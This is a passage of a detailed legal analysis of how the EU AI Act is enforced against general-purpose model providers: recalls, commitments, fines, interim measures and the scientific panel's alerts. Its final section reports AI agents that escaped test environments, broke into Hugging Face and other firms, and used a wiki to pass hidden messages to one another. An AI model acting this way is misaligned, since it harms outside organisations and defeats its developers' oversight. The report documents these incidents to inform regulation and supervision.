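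A hosted model runs on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control, and the weights stay there while customers send in requests. The provider could carry out a recall within hours by refusing requests from the EU, while still serving the rest of the world. The companies that built products on the model would suffer most. A translation service or a hospital's note-taking software might stop working, or behave differently after a hurried switch to another model. The Commission could limit the disruption by setting a later date for existing customers or by restricting only the dangerous function.

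A recall would achieve much less for a model with public weights. The Commission can order a provider to stop offering the download, because "making available on the market" includes supplying a model free of charge, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The provider can delete the files from its own pages and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot disable the copies that people already have. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, points out that an openly licensed model may run on thousands of deployments across the EU while its original provider no longer hosts it. BSA was objecting to the Commission's demands for access to servers, but this is a bigger problem for a recall.

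National authorities could still act against individual products that contain the model. But the Commission can keep the weights out of circulation only if it acts before their release, which is when an emergency power would be most useful.

### Commitments instead of an order

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue with the office. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding by decision and declares that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

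Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can plan attacks on water systems. The provider might commit to offering the relevant abilities only to vetted security firms and having an outside laboratory retest its safeguards every quarter. The office would get a remedy quickly, and the provider would avoid a public verdict. But nobody would learn whether the original safeguards had complied with the law, so other providers would have less guidance.

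Only providers of models with systemic risk can offer commitments under this procedure, and only for measures that reduce such a risk, so it can't settle a dispute about a copyright policy. For AI systems under the office's supervision, however, *Article 75b* allows a company to offer commitments on any relevant duty, and the office must give reasons if it rejects them as inadequate.

The rules for models also leave it unclear what happens to a provider that breaks a binding commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it mentions commitments only as a factor in setting the amount of a fine. The Commission could argue that breaking a commitment infringes the Act itself. A safer but slower course would be to request the same steps as a measure and fine the provider if it refused. For AI systems, the Omnibus made breaking a commitment a separate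 ground for a fine.

Christoph thinks the first dialogues will shape how providers see the office. If the dialogues produce only vague, non-binding assurances, he expects providers to conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

### How a fining case proceeds

Article 101, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, gives four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
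- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

If a provider waits three months before telling the office that its model disrupted a hospital's network, the European Commission's procedural rules (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) allow it to investigate, test the model and request measures before it opens proceedings. Proceedings may therefore open late, when the office already has most of its evidence.

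#### Preliminary findings and the reply

The Commission must then set out its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. The draft of March 2026 had set the minimum at 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, so the Commission compromised on the basic period. The Commission can extend the deadline on request, but it may ignore anything that arrives late.

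The reply cannot exceed 50 pages. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive this limit, but the final text does not provide for that. Each page can contain up to 4,700 characters, which gives the provider 235,000 characters, or almost 40,000 words, and annexes that contain only evidence do not count. That should be enough to explain why an incident report was late, but a dispute over whether a company's whole method of assessing risk meets the state of the art could need more.

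BSA raised a more serious objection, that the procedure has no oral hearing and no independent hearing officer. Both are standard in competition cases. BSA doubts that written submissions are enough in a dispute about a model's architecture or training, where a short conversation between engineers might clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise continue through several rounds of letters. The Commission added neither safeguard to the final rules.

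#### Access to the evidence

After it receives the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. Who may read a document depends on how confidential it is:

- The provider itself receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out.
- A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider chooses and names in advance, can normally read all documents on the file without redactions. They may not tell the provider what the redacted parts contain.
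- Nobody on the provider's side sees the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. The Commission can still use information from them if it needs it to prove an infringement.

The outside advisers matter because a file may contain documents from competitors or from a customer that complained. An adviser might discover that the Commission had accepted a similar delay from another provider. Within a week of gaining access, the advisers can ask for a non-confidential version to show their client, but the Commission grants this only in exceptional cases where it is essential to the defence.

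This protects trade secrets but makes the defence somewhat harder, because the engineers who understand the model best work for the provider and cannot read the full file. Outside technical experts will also be hard to find, for the same reason the office struggles to find evaluators. CCIA Europe nevertheless thought the draft gave outsiders too much access, and wanted to limit access to what each person needs to know. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents.

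#### Decision, closure and reopening

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. Otherwise it imposes one. The procedural rules set no deadline for either step, apart from the limitation period.

The Commission may reopen a closed case if the measures it requested do not work, if the provider breaks its commitments, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly, among other reasons. PPC Land noted that the draft allowed reopening "at any time". The final text omits those words, but its list of reasons is still open-ended, so the change may make little difference. CCIA Europe had wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence.

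The limitation period for fines is five years, starting on the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, on the day it ends. If a late incident report ends a breach on 1 December 2026, the Commission has until 1 December 2031 to impose a fine. If it sends an information request on 1 June 2030, the five years restart and run to 1 June 2035. Further requests can extend the period only to 1 December 2036, ten years after the breach ended, not counting any time the case spends in court. For a provider that never publishes its training summary, the period doesn't start because the breach is still continuing.

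Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
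|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The fixed amount therefore makes the ceiling proportionally higher for small providers. A start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than that amount. For AI systems, Article 99 of the Act limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two maximums. Article 101 has no such rule for models, so the start-up would have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

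That calculation assumes that the whole corporate group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers", and a subsidiary that develops a model for a large group might argue that only its own revenue matters. In competition law, the ceiling on fines depends on the whole group's turnover if the group acts as a single economic unit.

Christoph also reports a lower maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer information requests or refuse access to a model. Article 101 has no such tier, and its 3 percent ceiling applies to all four grounds. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading answers about AI systems, so he may have taken them from there.

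The maximum fine gives little indication of what a typical fine will be. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, but Article 101 contains no formula for calculating the amount. A provider that submitted a report three months late would presumably be fined much less than one that lied for three months about whether there had been an incident.

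### Daily penalties and the separate rules for AI systems

A one-off fine has little effect on a company that would rather pay than comply. Other EU laws therefore provide for periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies. Article 101 and the procedural rules both use the term, but Uuk pointed out in April that neither text gave the grounds, procedure or maximum for such payments, and the final rules did not add them. Because EU law requires a clear legal basis for any penalty, the Commission would take a considerable risk if it tried to impose daily payments on a model provider.

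It has that power over AI systems. *Article 75c*, which the Omnibus added, allows daily payments of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is:

€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.37 million per day

After a little over seven months, the total would exceed €300 million, the most the Commission could fine the same company for a breach involving a model.

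The Commission is preparing separate procedural rules for cases about the AI systems that only the AI Office supervises, such as a model developer's own chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft of 12 October 2026 that implements Articles 75c and 75d. The draft would not apply to cases against the providers of models as such, which stay under Regulation 2026/1755, but it has similar rules on access through outside advisers and on limitation periods. Public consultation ended on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

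A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could face two cases about the same fault, with different procedures and penalties. The Commission will have to decide early whether it is investigating the model or the chatbot, because an information request about one has different legal consequences from a request about the other.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine in the General Court, the EU's court of first instance, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the judges unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount and do not have to accept the Commission's view of what is proportionate. In competition cases, they have very rarely increased a fine.

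This special jurisdiction covers only fines. If a provider challenges a recall or another measure under Article 93, the judges can annul the decision but cannot replace it with their own. They also tend to leave the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments and focus on whether it got the facts right, gave adequate reasons and respected the provider's rights.

Timing would matter more than either point for a provider whose model is off the market. A judgment can take years, and by then the model would be obsolete. The provider could ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but would have to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges do not usually regard lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A start-up with a single model might meet that test, but Google would struggle to.

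### Interim measures before a case opens

Under Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. It needs a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning one that looks justified before a full investigation. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

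The AI Act does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose interim measures on models. CCIA Europe argues that the Commission therefore lacks this power, because Regulation 2026/1755 is an implementing act, a secondary law that sets out how to apply an existing one. It says legislators provided for interim measures only against AI systems, and it asked the Commission to delete the clause.

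The wording of the Act gives this argument considerable support. The Commission based its procedural rules on two mandates, one for the details of evaluations and the other for "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" in proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that keeps a model off the market before any proceedings begin does not fit easily under either. In 2026 the legislators gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority through Article 75a, but that article concerns only AI systems, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. They had also written interim measures directly into the Digital Services Act, so they could have done the same in the AI Act.

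Case law limits implementing acts too. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a dispute about an EU network of employment services, the European Parliament argued before the Court of Justice that an implementing measure may only give effect to rules that already exist in the underlying law. The Court agreed that such a measure may not supplement the law, even on minor points, but ruled against the Parliament because it found that the Commission had only added detail. Digital Policy Alert reports that in *Fenix International* (2023), a tax case about the platform OnlyFans, the Court also upheld an implementing rule, this one on when a platform counts as the supplier of a service.

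The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is the Court of Justice's decision in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). A Belfast camera dealer complained that the manufacturer Hasselblad had cut off its supplies, and asked the Commission for an interim order. The Commission refused because the competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures. The Court held that the Commission could order them anyway, because its power to make companies end an infringement would be "ineffectual or even illusory" if a company could do irreversible damage during the investigation.

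The Commission could make the same argument about Article 93. If a provider is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, an order to withdraw it a year later will be useless. CCIA Europe warns that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models, and it is right about models that people have already downloaded. Before release, however, a provider can easily obey an order not to publish, and no other order would work.

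The interim order in *Camera Care* would have protected a later decision to end the infringement, whereas proceedings under Regulation 2026/1755 lead to a fine or to closure. A fine is just as effective after the model has reached the market. To rely on this precedent, the Commission would therefore have to connect its interim order to a later measure under Article 93.

If a provider challenged an interim order, the court would have to decide whether Article 93 already includes a power to act provisionally. Without that power, the order would probably fail, because an implementing act cannot create it. If Article 93 does include the power, Article 5(3) only adds conditions for using it, and the court would then examine the safeguards. In *Camera Care*, the Court required interim measures to be temporary, limited to what the situation requires and compatible with the company's procedural rights.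 Article 5(3) sets no time limit and does not mention a hearing. CCIA Europe had asked, as a fallback, that the clause include a right to be heard and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission added neither, although Article 94 of the Act probably gives providers a right to be heard.

CCIA Europe is probably right that the Commission could not create this power in an implementing act. But the Commission may not need to, since Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model without a prior evaluation, and in an emergency it can postpone the hearing. Basing an urgent order directly on Article 93 would also make it clearer that the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring it. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders, so a provider that defied an order based only on Article 5(3) might escape a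 fine.

Uuk supports the emergency power but wanted it to go further. The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, which he called arbitrary because a serious risk may also appear during a long investigation. The Commission kept this restriction. It also did not adopt his proposal to state explicitly that the power covers models already on the market, though the wording is broad enough to include them.

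The courts may not settle the matter soon. The period for challenging the procedural rules directly ended in mid-October 2026. A provider that receives an interim order can still argue in its own case that Article 5(3) is invalid, but the Commission would first have to issue such an order, and it has been cautious about doing so even where nobody disputes its power. The EU's current competition regulation expressly allows interim measures, yet *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* (Vesterdorf, 2019) noted that the Commission had not imposed any since 2001. The Commission next imposed them in the month the article appeared, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

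## The scientific panel and its alerts

An emergency order against a model is useful only if the AI Office learns of the danger in time. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps to spot such dangers and can send the office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert.

Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the panel also helps to develop benchmarks and other methods for testing models, advises on which models carry systemic risk, and supports national market surveillance authorities that ask for help. It is separate from the AI Board and from the Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia.

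### How the Commission formed the panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It caps the panel at 60 members, whom the Commission selects after a public call. The Commission opened the call on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed it on 14 September. It did not announce its selection until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission had been able to designate models based on an alert since August 2025, but nobody could send one for the first ten months.

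Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. If enough suitable people apply, the panel must include between one and three nationals of each EU member state, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 members out of 60.

The European Commission's list of scientific panel members, last updated on 5 November 2026, has 49 names. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Miles Brundage from the United States and Zhijing Jin from China.

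National quotas are an odd way to choose scientists, because they would have excluded a fourth German, however outstanding. The rule is still looser than the one for the office's own staff, who must be EU citizens, so the office can use the panel to get advice from British and American specialists it could not hire.

Most members work in academia, and the rest in independent research, civil society or bodies linked to the public sector. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Two other members work at the same centre and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës from Belgium, who has led the think tank The Future Society. The members nominated both of them, as the regulation requires, but the Commission makes the formal appointment.

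### The grounds for an alert and the vote

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- A general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A model meets the conditions in Article 51 for having systemic risk.

The first ground concerns danger, and the panel would use it if, for example, a model's agents had begun to break into European hospitals' networks. The second concerns classification. The panel would use it if a provider treated a model as ordinary when it was as capable as the most advanced ones, even if the model had harmed nobody.

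The standard of suspicion is deliberately low because the office has powers to find out more and the panel doesn't. The alert must still give reasons, describe the relevant facts, name the provider's point of contact and include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information that members gathered themselves. The article describes the provider's model as already having systemic risk, but this cannot be meant literally, because the second ground for an alert exists for models that nobody has classified yet.

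Sending an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members. With 60 members, that means 31 votes however few people take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel could reverse this in its rules of procedure, which may allow a "silence procedure". Under that procedure, a proposal normally passes unless members object before a deadline.

Any group of members can begin preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office, but they are not paid for this work. The European Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, when it has appointed them as the task's rapporteur (the member who leads the work) or as a contributor.

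### What the office does with an alert

The alert goes to the office through a secure interface. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which cover requests for information, evaluations, and measures such as restricting a model. If it decides not to use any of them, it closes the alert.

The two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The office can ask for additional information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel provides the information. The regulation does not limit how often the office can ask.

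The Commission has no duty to act on an alert, since Article 90 provides only that it "may" exercise its powers. The preamble cannot make this mandatory, although *Recital 163* uses firmer wording, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The office has to evaluate the alert and decide how to respond, but it can decide to do nothing.

The regulation also does not require the office to give reasons when it closes an alert. This looks like an oversight, because it does require reasons when the office turns down a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's own request for information. Rejecting a warning from 31 experts seems to call for at least as much explanation.

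If the office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The panel's secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

### An example below the compute threshold

Suppose a company outside the EU releases a model with downloadable weights. Training took 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, 60 percent of the compute threshold, so the company did not notify the Commission. Two panel members download the weights and find that the model can discover and exploit software flaws about as well as the leading closed models. They draft an alert on the second ground.

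| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The panel approves the alert with 34 votes and sends it |
| 20 January | The office asks for the full test logs, so the alert no longer counts as complete |
| 3 February | The panel supplies the logs and a new period of two weeks begins |
| 17 February | On the last possible day, having informed the AI Board, the office decides to act |
| 18 February | The Commission sends the company a request for information under Article 91 |
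| No deadline | The Commission decides whether to designate the model |

The Commission has to request information first because it can go straight to testing only if a model already has systemic-risk status. The company may have few documents to send, since the open-source exemption covers technical documentation.

The Commission may not need them, because the panel members have already tested some of the abilities that count towards a designation. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes the same route from an alert to designation under Article 52.

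By then the weights would have been public for months, and no one could recall them. The designation would still oblige the company to test the model properly and report serious incidents, and it would serve as a warning to European firms that had built products on the model. The threshold could not have achieved this, and the alert would have done so only because two experts happened to pick this model out of the many that developers publish.

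### Asking the Commission to demand information

The panel cannot question a company itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so under Article 91 if a third of its members (20 people) support the request. The panel has to show that it needs the information for its task and is asking for no more than the task requires.

| | Qualified alert | Request for information |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed (of 60) | 31 | 20 |
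| Who can start it | Any members | Only a rapporteur appointed for a task |
| Time for the office to decide | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Reasons for a refusal | Not required | Required |
| Role of the AI Board | The office informs it before acting | The office reports to it regularly on requests and decisions |

The office can refuse the panel's request if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Even if the office agrees with the panel, under the regulation it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but is not required to.

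The rapporteur condition could be a bigger obstacle than the 20 votes. Members can start an alert by themselves, but the Commission or the secretariat appoints rapporteurs. Ten members who suspect a model is dangerous may therefore have no rapporteur among them and be unable to make a valid request. According to the preamble, the mechanism exists to equip the panel for its alerts. The simplest remedy would be for the Commission to appoint a rapporteur whenever a serious alert is in preparation, which the regulation already allows.

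### What members can see before they vote

If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, can read it. They get access for a limited time, through a secure channel, after the rapporteur has declared what they will use it for and how they will protect it. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security.

So at most three people see the confidential evidence. Even if all three vote for the alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who have not read it. The three can presumably tell their colleagues what they concluded but not show them the test results, so the others must decide whether to trust them.

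One argument for this secrecy is that the panel's 60 members have 37 nationalities between them and work for dozens of employers, so a developer would reasonably object to all of them reading how to get around its safeguards. But a court may one day ask what the majority based its suspicion on, and a colleague's assurance would be a weak basis.

Panel members can use public evidence, such as the safety reports developers publish with new models, academic papers and independent test results. They can run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, or query a hosted one as paying customers. If three members ask, the chair may also have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing would suit a discussion of test methods better than testimony from a whistleblower who fears being identified.

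Signatories of the Code of Practice file their safety frameworks and model reports with the AI Office, and the regulation contains no separate procedure for showing them to the panel. Some panel members may know more from their own jobs, but a member who has tested an unreleased model will usually have signed a confidentiality agreement with its developer.

The panel is therefore best placed to warn about models that are already public. It is much harder for the panel to judge a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally, although a warning at that stage would leave the Commission the most room to act.

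### Ties to developers and to the organisations that test for them

During their term, panel members may not be employees of a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that others might reasonably see as compromising, and update the declaration when circumstances change. The European Commission publishes these declarations with the members' biographies.

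The ban covers contracts between a provider and the expert, but it does not clearly cover those between a provider and the expert's employer, which are more common among people who test advanced models for a living. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, and Charlotte Stix has worked there too. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which has evaluated both companies' models. METR has said it accepts free access and computing credits for such work but no payment. Brundage and Jacob Hilton are former OpenAI employees.

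Career histories show past ties, and the declarations are meant to show whether those ties continue. None of these ties breaks the rule by itself. A former job at OpenAI may even make someone a better judge of OpenAI's answers. But staff at an organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access know that their employer has a reason to avoid annoying the developer.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted a stricter approach to conflicts of interest. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* objects to the Commission's plan to "actively manage" them, and cites David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that they have to be eliminated. By contrast, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, accepts members with research grants or testing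 contracts from industry, as long as enough others have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. It also calls for people in their twenties and thirties who work on frontier models now, and warns against "a panel of retirees".

ICCL's principle would exclude many of the few people who know how to test a frontier model, leaving the panel with less to say about the models that matter most. It would work well in a field with many neutral experts. The majority rule also gives some protection, because a few members with a conflict cannot block or force an alert unless the vote is close. But the panel's impartiality as a group helps little when only three people read the evidence. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns members to a task, and should be strictest at this stage. The regulation does not bar a member with a conflict from voting on an alert, although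 the panel's rules of procedure could.

CCIA Europe objected to panel members serving as evaluators. It wants evaluators to be independent of the Commission and the AI Board and chosen through open public procurement. Its concern about impartiality has some merit, because a member who voted for an alert might be reluctant to report later that the model was harmless.

Regulation 2025/454 contained a partial answer to CCIA Europe's complaint a year before it was made. When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the appointment could affect the member's impartiality in a task they already have on the panel. If so, another member takes over that task. This protects the panel's work from the evaluation, but CCIA Europe fears that the panel's work will bias the evaluation. The clause does not prevent this, and once the panel has sent its alert, the people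 who wrote it may have no current task to give up. Requiring open procurement for every evaluator would be slow in an emergency. Excluding those who drafted or voted for the alert would answer most of the objection and, if the vote was close, still leave the Commission dozens of experts to choose from.

### Distance from the Commission

Members also need some independence from the institution they advise, since an alert can imply that the office has missed something. They serve in a personal capacity and, under Article 68, may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. The Commission can dismiss them for breaching the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list giving an unwelcome opinion as a ground for dismissal.

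The panel depends on the Commission for almost all practical matters. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, which identifies members' conflicts of interest and monitors whether they follow the rules. The panel can adopt its rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. The Commission decides which members receive paid tasks, and in 2028 it will decide whose terms to renew.

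Two members have closer links to the office. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the office's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The office has taken on Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, and he was still on the panel's list in November. If the list is current, Abate could vote to send an alert and then advise the people who receive it. The regulation forbids members to work for a provider but has no equivalent rule about working for the Commission.

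The office cannot veto an alert once 31 members agree on it. It has more influence beforehand, when it can decline to appoint a rapporteur or to request documents that would have persuaded enough members to agree.

A provider might instead argue that the panel leans towards enforcement. The Future Society, Moës's current or former organisation, co-signed the open letter to EU leaders on AI safety. According to Uuk's summary, the letter calls for the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Still, the panel is large, and many of its members are academics in fields such as cybersecurity, law and machine learning with no known position on enforcement.

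### The first meetings

The panel held a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Members discussed models escaping human control, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the office's requests for information to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every instance in which a model had breached its containment. The announcement mentions neither a rapporteur nor a vote by a third of the members, so this was probably informal cooperation and not a use of the panel's own right to request information. If so, the regulation does not guarantee panel members access to the answers.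 But the cooperation took only weeks, and the office apparently welcomed the help.

In mid-November, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës presented the panel to the Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Two days later, they joined a discussion at the AI Board about how the three bodies could work together.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels. The office explained where it needed scientific advice and invited members to propose topics of their own. They then discussed the scope of their first work in five areas:

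- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

This is very close to the list of subjects on which the office has already hired contractors. The overlap is useful if panel members check the contractors' tests and thresholds, which few other people are qualified to do. But it also means the panel has so far planned its work around the office's priorities, whereas its alerts would be most valuable for a risk the office has overlooked.

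The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by 6 December 2026, and its account of the November meeting mentions none. The panel could have sent one without the public knowing, because the regulation does not include alerts in its publication requirement. That requirement covers the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. An alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have added little in October, because the office was already questioning both companies.

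## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of enforcement

In tests during the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into outside organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies about the incidents, which happened before it had the power to compel answers. By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing its first formal proceedings against model providers, although lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing.

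### July: the companies disclose the break-ins

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists four other platforms as victims.

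OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, Anthropic checked 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found problems in six. These six runs belonged to three separate incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic made the incidents public on 30 July.

The next day, a Commission official said that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

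Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, as 高 reports. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The official is more likely to be right on this narrow point, because they know directly what the Commission received. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. But the official gave no date, and "before they become public" could mean several days or an hour. The Commission may also have kept the news from the Parliament, in which case Benifei did learn of it from the blog post. Even by the Commission's account, it knew who was behind the attack because OpenAI chose to say so.

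### September: an incident report and talk of recalls

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed a different incident. Over two months in the spring, its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant Austrian wiki, which they used to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the incident report that the Commission confirmed two days later concerned this wiki, not Hugging Face.

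At the Commission's press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks, and in extreme cases could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

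A few days earlier, Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, had told MLex (2026) that the office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were "the height" of its powers, but Article 93 of the Act supports Regnier.

A recall would do little about these incidents, because taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from testing an unreleased one on its own servers. An order to isolate test environments better would help, but the Commission would need a formal evaluation first. It could threaten to withdraw a product that the company already sells, but it would then have to justify the withdrawal by that product's risks.

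### October and November: two sets of requests

In September, the Commission refused to say which companies had received its August requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

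Virkkunen also spoke to the scientific panel that day. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she named the same subjects as the August letters, so she was probably describing those letters.

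The office then sent a second set of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 25 November the European Commission announced that the panel had contributed questions to the office's requests "since" its meeting of 9 October. According to Virkkunen, the first requests had been sent by that day, so the panel's questions must have gone into a later one. The office asked about every breach of containment, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices.

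Uuk summarises a November report that supports this reading, by Maximilian Henning in the news outlet Rapporteur. Henning wrote that the Commission had requested "additional information" from the two companies on the same questions, and had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore very probably each received two sets of requests by late November. The Commission has not published the dates, but the first set probably dates from August, so the companies may have received only one new set in October and November. The main evidence against an August date is Euronews' account of 14 October, which Constantin relays. Euronews linked the requests known at that time directly to the break-ins and reported that the office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. If that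 is right, the office may have sent the first set in September or early October, but the panel's questions still came later.

### December: possible proceedings

In October Euronews wrote that the EU was "investigating" both companies. That was fair in the everyday sense of the word, since the AI Office was requesting information to find out whether they had broken the law. But the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company, and a request for information is not an accusation of infringement.

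On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anonymous sources said it could open proceedings that month or in January. In response to Bloomberg, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

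Both statements can be true, because officials can draft a case while they read the replies and drop it if the replies are good enough. The Commission had announced no proceedings by 6 December. Opening them would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not be a finding that the companies did anything wrong.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A decision by the end of January would fall just inside that period.

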